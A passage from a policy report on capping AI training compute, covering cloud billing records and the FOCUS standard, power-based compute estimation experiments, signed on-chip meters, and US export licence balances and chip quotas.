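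In 2024, Heim and colleagues thought that providers could probably recognise large-scale pre-training, which they expected to involve tens of thousands of accelerators, fairly constant utilisation, regular communication patterns and little external network traffic. They cite classifiers, programs trained to sort jobs into types, that reached 95% accuracy on a data set of more than 3,000 accelerator workloads. Those classifiers identified which of ten model architectures a job used, which is a different problem from telling training from inference. Researchers had also run most of the jobs themselves on a few kinds of hardware, and nobody was trying to hide anything. Even a 5% error rate would mislabel 50 of every 1,000 jobs, and each mistake could lead to a false report to a regulator.

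Heim and colleagues suggest combining the methods. The customer would declare what it planned to run, the provider would compare the declaration with its measurements, and staff would investigate doubtful cases. This seems more realistic than leaving the decision to a classifier, especially now that developers put much more compute into reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model generates practice answers much as it answers users, so many of the chips in a training run may appear to be running inference. Traffic between those chips and the ones updating the parameters might reveal that they are part of the same training run.

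A regulator could also require developers to keep licensed training in separate accounts, then count every hour used in those accounts against the cap. That would make it easy to calculate how much of the cap a developer had used. Inspectors would still have to look for training in the developer's other accounts, which would be the obvious place to hide it.

### Different chips, number formats and tokens

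Accelerator-hours are directly comparable only between chips of the same type. An A100 peaks at 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so one H100-hour equals about 3.2 A100-hours. The bill shows which chip the customer rented, so a registry could convert the hours using a table of rates.

The number format causes more trouble because it doesn't appear on the bill. With 8-bit numbers, the H100's peak doubles to 1,979 trillion operations per second. A developer that achieved 55% of this would perform about 1,090 trillion per second, about 10% more than the 16-bit peak that the registry uses as its "firm ceiling". The registry could use the peak for the fastest format instead, but that would double the count for a developer training with 16-bit numbers.

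US export controls avoid the problem with total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. The H100's TPP is about 15,800 for both 16-bit operations (989 × 16) and 8-bit operations (1,979 × 8). A licence in TPP-hours would therefore give each chip one rate, and nobody would need to know which format the customer used. But the cap would no longer be in FLOP, and a developer that switched from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers could perform twice as many operations on the same licence.

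A company that orders fine-tuning from a model developer may pay by the token and never rent a chip, while the developer's cloud provider bills the developer for the hardware. Heim and colleagues' definition of a compute provider excludes services that sell access to ready-made models. To count this work against the customer's licence, the developer would have to convert tokens into FLOP, and the registry would have to subtract the same hardware hours from the developer's own account.

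Converting tokens to FLOP requires knowing the model's size, which the developer may keep secret. Ordinary fine-tuning on one billion tokens takes about 3×10^21 FLOP for a model with 500 billion parameters, but a tenth of that for one with 50 billion. Many services leave the original parameters fixed and train a small add-on. This reduces the count from 6 operations per parameter per token to about 4, because they can skip working out how each original parameter should change. The customer's invoice might show one billion tokens in each case. Most such orders would be too small to matter, since a customer would need about 330 billion tokens on the larger model to use 1% of a 10^26 FLOP licence.

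### A common format for usage records

A registry would be much easier to run if every provider sent its records in one format. One existing candidate is the FinOps Foundation's *FinOps Open Cost and Usage Specification* (FOCUS, 2026). FinOps means managing cloud spending, and FOCUS standardises bills so that customers can compare providers. Its designers take account of existing data from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Amazon's cloud division made support for version 1.2 generally available in December 2025, according to the Linux Foundation's *FinOps Foundation Launches FOCUS 1.3 to Deepen Cloud and SaaS Billing Transparency* (2025). Version 1.4 of the specification followed in June 2026.

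A FOCUS record can hold most of what an hourly charge needs. It gives the start and end of each charge, the quantity consumed and its unit, the region, the resource and the account. It can also name the type of machine and the number of graphics chips in it. If a customer rents a machine with eight H100s for 24 hours, the registry can calculate

8 × 24 × 3,600 × 9.89×10^14 × 0.4 ≈ 2.7×10^20 FLOP

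from the record, a table of chip speeds and an assumed utilisation of 40%. A licensing authority would have to make the machine details compulsory, because FOCUS allows providers to leave them blank.

FOCUS has no standard columns for FLOP, utilisation, number format, type of workload or licence number, but it allows custom columns, so providers could add them. A developer could also put its licence number in a tag, which is a label customers can attach to their machines. But the developer could leave the tag off machines it wanted to hide, so the provider would have to enter the licence number itself.

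The account number cannot replace a licence number because FOCUS requires it to be unique only within the company that issues the invoice. The same developer will normally have unrelated account numbers at Providers A, B and C, and may have several at each.

FOCUS has separate fields for the company that hosts the machines, the one that provides the service and the one that sends the invoice. When a reseller sells cloud capacity under its own name, the host knows what the machines did but may not know who the final customer is, while the reseller knows the customer but may know little about the machines. The registry could debit the same hours twice if both companies report them, and won't debit them at all if each leaves the reporting to the other. The simplest solution is probably for the host to report the hours and the reseller to supply the licence number, with a shared resource number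 to match the two records.

FOCUS also distinguishes used from unused capacity that a customer has booked in advance. This would only partly help identify idle chips, because a customer that starts its machines but runs no calculations on the accelerators has presumably still "used" its booking.

Since version 1.3, FOCUS has been able to link each charge to a contract in which the customer commits to buying a certain amount. This comes close to the record a licence would need, with an identifier, a quantity, a unit, a period and the amount each charge contributes. But these contracts set a minimum rather than a cap, so the provider has no reason to stop the customer from buying more. Providers can also correct charges after a billing period has closed. This is routine in accounting, but it means a registry might discover weeks later that a developer had already used up its licence.

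SiliconANGLE's *The next frontier for FOCUS* (2026) points out that existing billing frameworks were not designed for AI clusters or for services sold by the token. According to TechTarget, the FinOps Foundation planned version 1.5 of its FOCUS specification for December 2026, and Techstrong IT's *FinOps Foundation Extends Specification to Rein in Cloud Costs* reports that this version will track tokens directly. That should help with fine-tuning bills, although a token count doesn't show the size of the model.

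### Developers that own their data centres

A developer with its own data centre can produce the same records, and FOCUS covers internal computing platforms. But the developer lacks the check that exists when a customer pays a separate cloud provider and each side has a reason to verify the bill. This makes the recorded hours much easier to alter than Heim and colleagues' assessment of ordinary billing data suggests.

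Heim and colleagues recognise the danger of under-reporting and extend it to close partnerships, such as those between OpenAI and Microsoft or Anthropic and Amazon at the time. Both partners may profit from faster AI development, so both may want to under-report it. They recommend extra outside scrutiny and protection for whistleblowers, and suggest that governments might license the compute providers themselves. A provider that filed false records could then lose its licence or its access to new chips. These safeguards would be essential for a metered licence, since several of the developers most likely to need one own large data centres.

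### The American plan for provider reports

The US government nearly required cloud companies to report large training runs. Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to require reports when a foreign customer used an American provider to train a model with more than 10^26 operations. The department proposed rules in January 2024 that would also have required providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of every foreign customer. Critics considered the identity checks ineffective against cyberattacks, bad for privacy and harmful to American competitiveness.

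Heim and colleagues supported the reports but wanted them to cover American customers as well. They also pointed out that the government had no clear power to make a provider stop a foreign customer's training run over what the model might do later. The department would have received information about large runs, but it wouldn't have kept a balance or refused more compute when a customer reached a limit.

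The department had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the reporting plan seems to have gone no further. A different kind of rule took effect on 19 November 2026, which the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), says is meant to stop companies using foreign data centres to get around restrictions on American chips. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre that gives customers based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo access to more than 12 million TPP, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

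That is the capacity of about 760 H100s. The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several that work together, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting the chips between linked buildings. It doesn't depend on how long the customer uses the chips. At 40% utilisation, 760 H100s could perform about 9.5×10^24 FLOP in a year, and a provider could stay below the threshold without recording any of that computation. The American government has thus moved from asking how much foreign customers compute to limiting the hardware they can access.

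### What customers would have to disclose

Egan and Heim argue that oversight through providers doesn't require sacrificing privacy, because providers already know how much compute each customer uses. This is a good answer to fears of new surveillance inside the data centre, at least if the registry counts usage in hours, but a weaker one for customers who don't want the provider to pass the information on. Weekly totals for a named developer could reveal when a large training run began and roughly how big it was, which competitors would want to know.

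Machine-level measurements are more sensitive. Heim and colleagues warn that some could expose details of a customer's data, and say providers would need clear rules for collecting, storing and using them. Several large cloud companies also develop their own AI models, so a customer might be giving a rival a detailed picture of how it trains. The proposed discount for developers that share their counters would at least let each company decide whether the saving was worth it.

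Reports that cross borders raise further difficulties. The EU's highest court has twice struck down agreements on sending personal data to the United States because they didn't protect Europeans' privacy well enough. Chinese law requires companies to assist the country's intelligence services, and in 2022 the US government used its surveillance powers to obtain access to more than 42,000 Microsoft accounts. A foreign developer could reasonably doubt that a usage registry would be used only for accounting. Heim and colleagues suggest that when a customer is from an allied country, American providers could report to that country's government, which might then share some of the information.

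Each report to a registry could contain only a licence number, a period and an amount, while the provider kept the detailed records in case of an audit. Secure hardware might eventually reduce the need to trust the provider. Chips such as the H100 can run a program in a protected area and produce a signed confirmation of certain facts about it without revealing the code or data. As of 2024, nobody had fully tested this for regulatory checks, and one method for proving how a developer had trained a model still required the developer to show sensitive data to the inspector.

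The providers wouldn't need to see one another's figures. Before approving another week of work, Provider B could ask the registry whether the licence had enough compute left and receive only a yes or no. Provider B would still learn from a refusal that the developer had nearly used up its allowance elsewhere.

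## Estimating training compute from electricity use

Electricity use could provide a separate check on a provider's records. A regulator could estimate a training run's FLOP by dividing the energy the run used by the energy needed per operation, without seeing the developer's code or data. This is difficult because the energy per operation varies and data centres also use electricity for many other things.

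### An experiment with two V100s

In 2026, a researcher supported by the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory tried estimating training compute from electricity use on a small scale. The test machine had two Nvidia V100 accelerators joined by a fast direct link. V100s are several generations old but were once used to train frontier models. A script trained language models on random tokens. Each chip held a full copy of the model, worked on its own data, and averaged its results with the other chip's after every step.

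The estimator had no access to the script. It used three signals:

- the power draw, which the researcher read twice a second from a sensor on each chip's circuit board
- memory activity, meaning the share of time that each chip's memory interface was busy
- the amount of data that passed between the two chips.

The formula starts with the total energy, subtracts the energy spent on anything other than arithmetic, and divides the rest by the energy needed per operation:

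C = (E − aM − bN − pt) ÷ e

C is the compute in trillions of operations, and E is the energy in joules that the chips used beyond their idle draw. M is the number of terabytes moved between the chips and their memory, N is the number moved across the link, and t is the duration in seconds. The constants a and b are the joules needed to move a terabyte in memory and on the link, p is the overhead in watts of running any job, and e is the joules needed for a trillion operations.

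Suppose, with invented figures, that a ten-minute job uses 300,000 joules above idle. Memory traffic accounts for 30,000, the link for 10,000 and overhead for 60,000, which leaves 200,000 joules for arithmetic. At 5 joules per trillion operations, the job performed 40,000 trillion operations, or 4×10^16 FLOP.

To find the constants, the researcher fitted the formula to jobs whose compute was known. Those figures came from FlopCounterMode, a tool in the PyTorch software library that records the size of every calculation as a program runs. Multiplying an m×k table of numbers by a k×n table, for example, takes about 2mkn operations. The tool counted one chip's operations per step, and the researcher multiplied that count by the number of steps and by two, the number of chips.

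The experiment began with 91 model configurations, which varied in width, number of layers, length of text and other settings. The researcher kept the 88 that had both chips busy at least 80% of the time, since a real developer would want to use its hardware fully. (A busy chip can still be far below its peak throughput, so this is not the same as 80% utilisation.) Each configuration ran ten times. The researcher then calibrated the estimator on a random two-thirds of the configurations, tested it on the remaining third, and repeated the split 200 times.

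### Why power alone did better than three signals

The median error was 15.1% with all three signals. Removing link traffic did not change it, but also removing memory activity lowered it to 12.9%, so the memory signal seems to have made the estimates less accurate.

An extra signal can make estimates for new jobs worse, even though it generally can't worsen the fit during calibration, when a useless signal can be assigned zero energy. The fit may assign the signal an energy value that suits the calibration jobs but is wrong for new ones. This is more likely when signals rise and fall together, as power and memory activity often do, because the fit can't identify which of them explains the compute. The memory signal was also crude. It measured how often the interface was busy, and the estimator converted this into terabytes by assuming that the memory always ran at its top speed of 900 gigabytes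 per second. Any error in that figure directly affected the estimate of the energy left for arithmetic.

A small neural network with two layers of 32 units reduced the median error to 10.4%. It used all three signals, the duration, and ratios between them, so the extra signals may contain useful information that a linear formula can't extract. But the researcher didn't train a network on power alone, so it's hard to know how much the extra signals helped. The target was an error below 10%, which the same researcher had previously reached on a much smaller Nvidia device.

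These tests assumed an honest developer. When the researcher altered the workloads to mislead the estimator, the median error rose to about 25%, and in the worst case the estimate was 41% too low.

### What the errors would mean for a cap

The table applies the three median errors to a licence for 10^26 FLOP and to the 40,000 accelerators in the earlier example, which together perform 1.38×10^24 FLOP a day.

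| Estimator | Median error | Same error on 10^26 FLOP | Equivalent work by 40,000 accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula, three signals | 15.1% | 1.5×10^25 | 11 days |
| Formula, power alone | 12.9% | 1.3×10^25 | 9 days |
| Neural network | 10.4% | 1.0×10^25 | 7.5 days |

The median error was 10%, so half of the errors were larger and a regulator could not treat 10% as a safe limit. Even if no error exceeded 10%, a meter that read 10% low would show 10^26 FLOP, the licensed cap, when the developer had used 1.11×10^26. The regulator could allow for this by stopping runs at a reading of 9×10^25. But a developer whose meter read 10% high would then have to stop after only 8.2×10^25 FLOP, almost a fifth below its cap.

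How serious this is depends on whether the errors are random or systematic. Random errors are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, so they partly cancel when the registry adds up many readings. A calibration bias pushes every reading in the same direction. If a meter has a bias b and each of n equal intervals also has an independent random error of typical size σ, the typical error in the total is

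√(b² + σ²/n).

If each daily reading had a random error of 10% and no bias, the total after 72 days would be off by about 1.2%, or less than a day's work. Hourly readings with the same random error would reduce this to 0.24%, or about four hours' work, but only if the errors in neighbouring hours were independent. If the readings had a bias of 10%, the total would be off by about 10% however many readings the registry took.

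The error in the V100 experiment looks more like bias. Each configuration ran ten times, but the three-signal formula's median estimate was still more than 20% off for many of them. The error seems to depend on the model being trained. A developer normally trains the same model for the whole run, so its meter could be wrong by a similar amount every day.

In *Part-time Power Measurements*, Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023) tested the power sensors on more than 70 Nvidia chips and compared some of them with an external meter. On one chip, repeating a measurement reduced the spread of the results to about 0.5%, but their average stayed about 5% too low. Most of the sensors they could check were within 5% of the true power, some too high and some too low. In a large cluster, these errors might largely cancel out, but an error common to all the sensors would not.

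Yang and colleagues found that each sensor's readings rose almost exactly in line with the true power, so a regulator could correct the bias in a chip's readings with a factor derived from one comparison with a good meter. *Calibrating Microgrid Simulations for Energy-Aware Computing Systems* (2026) notes that there has been no significant effort to check such sensors against a verified standard while they are in use. Under a licence, inspectors would also need to recalibrate the energy per operation, probably by running part of the developer's own training job and counting its operations directly. Running the job would give up some of the secrecy that makes power measurements attractive.

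### How much energy an operation takes

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured how much the energy per operation can vary on an A100. The number format made the biggest difference, with the most energy-intensive format using about 13.5 times as much energy as the least. The values being multiplied made nearly a twofold difference, because they determine how many of the chip's transistors switch. For 16-bit arithmetic alone, an operation took between 1.10 and 2.19 trillionths of a joule. A compute estimate based on the midpoint of that range could be wrong by a third in either direction.

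The V100 experiment avoided most of this variation because every job used 16-bit numbers and trained on random tokens. A frontier developer may mix several formats in one run, so the experiment's 10% error is probably optimistic for a meter that doesn't know which formats the developer is using. But Kimpson and colleagues found that A100s of the same model agreed to within 2–3%, so a regulator might be able to calibrate a few chips and apply the results to thousands. They also conclude that power readings alone constrain compute only weakly when an operator is trying to hide work.

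A power meter responds to every operation the hardware performs, so its readings would include the energy used to recompute activations, just as performance counters include the recomputed operations.

### From two chips to a data centre

The experiment differs from a real licence most in the size and complexity of the system. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150-megawatt Meta data centre with 83,000 of Nvidia's GB200 accelerators. At Meta's operating limit of 1,020 watts each, the accelerators would draw about 85 megawatts, little more than half the site's capacity. The rest supplies processors, storage, network switches, fans and cooling. Cooling needs more power in summer, so the site's total electricity use can change even when the amount of training doesn't.

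Meters closer to the chips avoid some of these problems. In Meta's racks, the accelerators account for just over 70% of the power. But Ardestani and colleagues found that the meters in the racks' power supplies consistently read too high. They discovered the error by comparing the readings with those from an oscilloscope and from sensors on the electrical panels, and corrected it by using the 70th percentile of each minute's readings instead of the maximum. Averaging over thousands of racks would not have revealed the error, because all the meters were off in the same direction.

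Operators also change their chips' power limits. Meta's engineers projected that lowering the limit from 1,200 to 1,000 watts would reduce each chip's performance by 5%. If the chips run at their limits, the same training would then take about 12% less energy, and a meter calibrated at 1,200 watts would underestimate compute by about 12%. Meta raised the limit from 960 to 1,020 watts after installation.

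Meta runs some calculations only to use electricity. In a large training run, thousands of chips pause and restart together, causing swings in power demand that could damage electrical equipment. Meta's software fills the pauses with dummy calculations that can draw nearly 800 watts per chip. These contribute nothing to the model, but a power meter and a meter that counted operations would both count them toward the licensed cap.

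The chips' own sensors have gaps too. On the V100, the sensor covers only half the running time, and the experiment's two readings a second covered about 2% of it. These gaps matter little if the work is steady. Yang and colleagues found that the sensors on A100s and H100s covered only a quarter of the running time, and that the error could become large when a job's power rose and fell in time with the sensor. According to *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* (2026), this work helped motivate Nvidia to include energy counters in its software, which add up the energy over time. Kimpson and colleagues, who relied on the A100's counter for their own measurements, report that Nvidia publishes no accuracy figure for it. They leave extending their method from one chip to a whole facility as an open question.

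Power readings could still help find large discrepancies. If Provider A reported 10,000 busy accelerators while 20,000 were running, a meter with a 20% error would be accurate enough to reveal the difference. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), inspectors would check the computation that a developer declared, then use power meters to see whether it added up to roughly the expected total. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, also rates power monitoring as ready for coarse detection, but found no published study of how often it would misclassify other work as AI training.

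### Meters that sign their own readings

A more direct approach would be for each accelerator to count its own work and sign the result. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes the process:

1. The chip generates two linked cryptographic keys. The private key stays in a security module on the chip, and the verifier receives the public key.
2. A meter records the chip's activity, ideally in a protected area that the operator can't alter.
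3. The security module uses the private key to sign the reading.
4. The verifier uses the public key to confirm that the reading came from that chip and that nobody has changed it.

Attestation, in which the meter signs each reading, would let a registry accept readings without trusting the cloud provider that passed them on. If each reading were a running total, the registry could subtract last week's figure from this week's, and the next report would include any operations missing because a report was lost. But a signature would not show that a reading was accurate, since a meter that counted 10% too few operations would still produce a genuine signature.

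The designers would also have to choose what to count, such as uses of the arithmetic circuits, data transfers, energy or clock cycles (the regular ticks that time a chip's work). Clock cycles are relatively easy to track and hard to tamper with, but the clock keeps ticking while a chip waits for data. Counting them against the cap would therefore be similar to counting accelerator-hours, and would penalize inefficient developers in the same way. Counting uses of the arithmetic circuits would come closer to measuring FLOP.

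Signed counts from individual chips still wouldn't show which model the work went into. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a separate "guarantee processor" beside each accelerator. This processor would attach a receipt to each of the accelerator's results, recording the computation used to produce it. The next chip would add its own work and pass the receipt on, until the receipts added up to the total computation used to produce the finished model. Dummy calculations would presumably not be counted, since no later result would depend on them.

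The receipts would need careful bookkeeping, because thousands of chips use one another's results and the same operations could easily be counted twice. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests a log that identifies each source of computation, and estimates that a log of one million sources would take up about 30 megabytes. The log would also record data brought in from outside, since earlier computation may have produced it.

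Some designs would let the chip enforce the limit as well. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of small security circuits into each accelerator. Each circuit would hold a usage allowance that starts at zero, rises when the chip receives a signed licence, and falls by one with every operation the circuit authorises. At zero, the circuit would stop working and the chip would become unusable. Ten thousand of these circuits would take up less than 1% of an H100.

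For the 40,000 accelerators in the example, a registry could give each chip enough allowance for one day, about 3.5×10^19 FLOP, and deduct it from the licence in advance. The developer then couldn't overshoot the cap on those chips, even if the weekly reports arrived late. In Petrie's design, however, the allowance returns to zero whenever the chip loses power. If a chip lost power at noon, the developer would lose half a day's allowance unless the chip could also send the registry a signed record of the unused amount.

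### What exists in 2026

Parts of this technology are already available. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence service collects operating data from customers' accelerators and uses cryptography to check the chips' integrity. It became generally available in May 2026, free of charge, for the three most recent families of Nvidia data-centre chips, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026). An integrity check can help show that a chip is genuine and unmodified, but it doesn't certify how many operations the chip has performed.

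Intel has come closer to a usage meter, though for ordinary processors. Its On Demand scheme lets customers pay to unlock features of a chip they already own. *Add meter certificate support* (Box, 2022), a patch for the Linux operating system, adds a way to read a "meter certificate" that records how much a customer has used the unlocked features. Intel made the certificate for billing, so it doesn't need to resist tampering by a government or a company with billions of dollars at stake.

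No accelerator yet produces a signed FLOP count suitable for a licence. Ansari rates on-chip compute metering as "requires R&D", meaning technically plausible but without a working prototype. The review compares three designs. Adapting the chips' existing performance counters would be cheapest, but chipmakers intended them for debugging, and operators can reach them through the chip's built-in software. A guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure would be easier to protect, but it might slow the accelerator and would be a single point of failure. Security circuits spread across the chip would provide thousands of backups, but no enclosure would protect them.

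Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such a meter, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have one, for a total of five and a half to eight years. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes FLOP quotas enforced by the chip itself, also estimates that these would take several years. Retrofitting could be faster. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that adding a secure processor and a tamper-proof enclosure to existing chips or servers would take one to three years. A licensing authority that wanted to start sooner would have to count most developers' usage against the cap by the hour and use power readings to check for large errors.

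## US export licences and chip quotas

Hourly compute records are useful to a licensing authority only if someone deducts the recorded use from a running balance. The United States already keeps such balances for exports. A company may hold a licence to ship goods up to a certain dollar value, and the government subtracts the value of each shipment from that total. American officials have also set quotas for AI chips in total processing performance (TPP), the export-control measure of a chip's capacity. This section uses the licences to explain how to deduct use from a cap and the chip quotas to examine the strengths and weaknesses of a common unit.

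### How an exporter draws down a licence

An exporter declares each shipment through the Automated Export System (AES), the US government's electronic filing system. If AES accepts the filing, it returns a transaction number as confirmation and subtracts the shipment's value from the licence. Officials call this decrementing the licence.

The State Department licenses exports of weapons and other military items. The balance on each licence falls by the value of each accepted shipment, as the Census Bureau's *Understanding Basic Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (DDTC) License Requirements* explains. When the balance reaches zero, the Automated Export System (AES) sends the exporter an informational message. The exporter must then apply to add value to the licence or apply for a new one.

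The US Commerce Department licenses exports of commercial goods that could have military uses, including advanced chips. On 28 July 2016, the Automated Export System (AES) began deducting the value of each shipment from the relevant licence, according to *Decrementing Export Licenses in the Automated Commercial Environment (ACE)* (2016), by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Exporters had suggested automating the count, as the government had already done for arms licences. They could now learn a licence's remaining value when they filed, but AES still accepted filings that exceeded it. It returned a message and a transaction number, and the balance could go negative. Filings didn't fail even when they exceeded BIS's shipping tolerance of 10% over the licence value.

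Suppose a company has a Commerce Department licence to ship goods worth $10 million and makes four shipments. With the tolerance, it may ship goods worth up to $11 million.

| Shipment | Declared value | Balance afterwards | What the message reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4 million | $6 million | The remaining value |
| 2 | $3.5 million | $2.5 million | The remaining value |
| 3 | $3 million | –$0.5 million | This filing exceeds the licence value |
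| 4 | $1 million | –$1.5 million | An earlier filing had used up the licence, and this one exceeds the tolerance |

The exporter would get a transaction number for all four, including the last.

BIS described this arrangement in August 2016 and may have tightened it since. In guidance last revised in April 2022, the Census Bureau still described an informational message for arms licences. It warned that companies with many shipments can easily overlook these messages, and that noticing them could save an exporter from penalties, delays or the seizure of its goods.

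AES can block a filing by returning a "fatal error". When the error concerns a licence, the Census Bureau advises exporters to check the expiry dates first, so an expired licence can apparently stop a filing. A used-up Commerce Department licence, at least in 2016, could not. BIS wanted the messages to help exporters track their own use and correct mistakes quickly, which doesn't require blocking filings. A block could also delay a lawful shipment because someone had typed an extra zero in an earlier filing.

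A compute registry that worked this way would record an overrun accurately but not prevent it. Officials can sometimes seize goods before they leave the country, but they can't take back computation that has already improved a model. The case for blocking debits in real time, as the EU does under its refrigerant gas quotas, is therefore stronger for compute than for goods. But mistaken blocks would be expensive, since a wrong entry at one provider could leave tens of thousands of accelerators idle at the others.

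The tolerance would be hard to justify as well. On a licence for 10^26 FLOP, 10% is about a week's work for the 40,000 accelerators in the earlier example. A tolerance also adds to any measurement error. If the registry allowed readings up to 1.1×10^26 and the meters read 10% low, the developer could perform

1.1×10^26 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 1.22×10^26 FLOP

without triggering a violation. It would be simpler to set a lower cap and allow no tolerance, or to reserve the tolerance for errors that the developer could prove.

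### Why shipments are easier to count than operations

An exporter knows what a shipment contains and declares it before the goods leave, so the government needs only one entry per shipment. Training cannot be recorded in a single entry like this, because the 40,000 accelerators in the example generate 960,000 accelerator-hours a day and the customer can change what the chips are doing from one second to the next.

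The declared value of a shipment is also easier to check than training compute. An exporter could understate the value to preserve the licence balance, but the buyer has an invoice and a record of payment, and a customs officer can inspect the goods. With an accelerator-hour, there is nothing left to inspect afterwards except records. A bill may prove that the hour took place, but the registry still has to convert it into FLOP using an assumed or measured utilisation.

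Finally, AES is a national system run by agencies of one government. An American exporter can't avoid the count by filing its next shipment in Germany. In the compute example, Providers A, B and C are in three jurisdictions, and each would have to send its records to a registry its own government might not control.

A registry could treat computation more like shipping by requiring providers to file a declaration before each block of work. For instance, Provider A's 20,000 accelerators perform about 4.8×10^24 FLOP in a week. Provider A could declare that amount every Monday and let the developer continue only after getting a transaction number from the registry. The registry would count one event a week instead of millions of accelerator-hours, although someone would still have to check afterwards that the chips had done roughly what Provider A declared.

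### Quotas for countries and companies

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration published a much more ambitious system of chip quotas. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country. BIS reasoned that developers need large clusters of chips to train the most advanced models, so the United States could influence where that happened by controlling where the chips went. BIS was also worried about Chinese companies that bought chips through foreign subsidiaries.

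The rule gave most countries outside a group of close allies an allocation of 790 million TPP. Countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, were not eligible. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the allocation was worth

790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 H100s.

A country could fill its allocation with any mix of controlled chips, and officials needed only a table of chip specifications to calculate how much of the allocation each order would use.

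BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* explains how BIS planned to track the quotas. A public dashboard would show each country's allocation and the amount licensed so far. When BIS approved a licence, it would count the approved TPP against the allocation of the country receiving the chips, whereas a dollar balance in AES falls when the exporter files a shipment. Counting at approval, much like a reservation, would have prevented BIS from approving more chips than the quota allowed, but chips that a company had permission to buy and never bought could have used up some of the quota.

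A data-centre company that met strict security requirements could have become a "validated end user", with its own chip allocation and no need for a separate licence for each purchase. In BIS's example, a company without this status draws on its host country's allocation. Once BIS validates it for that country, its new chips count against its own allocation instead.

This rule prevents double counting because each chip is counted against only one account. A compute registry would need a similar rule for a developer that rents through a reseller or orders fine-tuning from another company. But the country allocation did not limit the total computing hardware in a country. A country with several validated companies could have had far more than 50,000 H100s.

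### One consignee and many exporters

The Diffusion Rule's exception for small orders was the part that most resembled a compute licence. It let a company receive up to 26.9 million TPP of advanced chips in a calendar year without an export licence, according to a notice from BIS (2025). That is about 1,700 H100s. The limit applied to the "ultimate consignee", the final recipient of the goods. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) specifies that this meant the entity that owned the chips.

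The consignee could buy from any number of exporters. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rulemaking* (2025) notes that the number of shipments was unrestricted as long as the total stayed within the annual volume. The exception therefore had the same structure as a compute licence shared among cloud providers, in which several suppliers count against one limit.

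Suppose three exporters each sell 600 H100s to the same company. Each sale amounts to about 9.5 million TPP, well within the limit, but together they come to 28.4 million, about 6% over the limit. Each exporter knows only about its own sale. Only the company, which wants more chips, is sure to know the total.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relied on that company to certify its compliance and to report when it had reached the limit. Filers in the Automated Export System had to use the right licence code, and could get a fatal error for entering the wrong type of item, destination or mode of transport. BIS's instructions to filers did not include a running total of the consignee's total processing performance.

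BIS could presumably have calculated a total for each consignee from the filings, since each filing should identify the consignee and the goods. That would have caught an honest mistake in the example, if all three shipments left from the United States. But the exception also covered reexports, which are shipments of American chips from one foreign country to another, and these don't pass through American customs. BIS tried to limit the gaps by excluding distributors and transfers within a country from the exception. A compute registry would have much the same remaining gap if it received records from Provider A but not from Provider C.

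Counting chips by owner would also have worked poorly for rented computing. A cloud company would have used up its own allowance by buying 1,700 H100s, whoever rented them. A developer could have rented from ten such companies and used 17,000 H100s without owning any. A training licence would have to count by customer, although counting by owner makes sense for a rule about where hardware goes.

### Why the quotas were never tested

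Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the Diffusion Rule. That month, after protests from industry and allied governments, BIS announced it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The quotas stayed in the regulations for another year and a half, and exporters were unsure which other parts still applied, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026).

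Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) reports that BIS clarified in June 2026 that exporters must keep applying for licences when a transaction involves a company headquartered in China or another listed country. Until further notice, legitimate data-centre operators could keep using chips they already had.

On 19 November 2026, a new rule formally ended the Diffusion Rule by removing most of it from the regulations. BIS kept an exception for chipmakers and the worldwide reach of its controls over foreign-made chips based on American technology. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) states that the agency had never enforced the Diffusion Rule.

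There is therefore no evidence of how many consignees would have reported honestly or whether BIS could have kept its dashboard up to date. The rule shows that a government was willing to measure many kinds of chip in one unit and assign balances in that unit to countries and companies, but not that the balances would have been accurate.

### A limit tied to American sales

Until January 2026, BIS reviewed applications to export advanced AI chips to China with a presumption of denial. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for chips such as Nvidia's H200, provided that each chip has a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth.

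The rule does limit volume. For each product, an applicant must certify that China and Macau together will receive at most half as many units as it has shipped to American customers for use in the United States. A company that had shipped 400,000 H200s to those customers could ship up to 200,000 to China and Macau. The H200 has the same peak throughput as the H100, so those 200,000 chips would total about 3.2 billion TPP, four times what the Diffusion Rule had allotted to a country.

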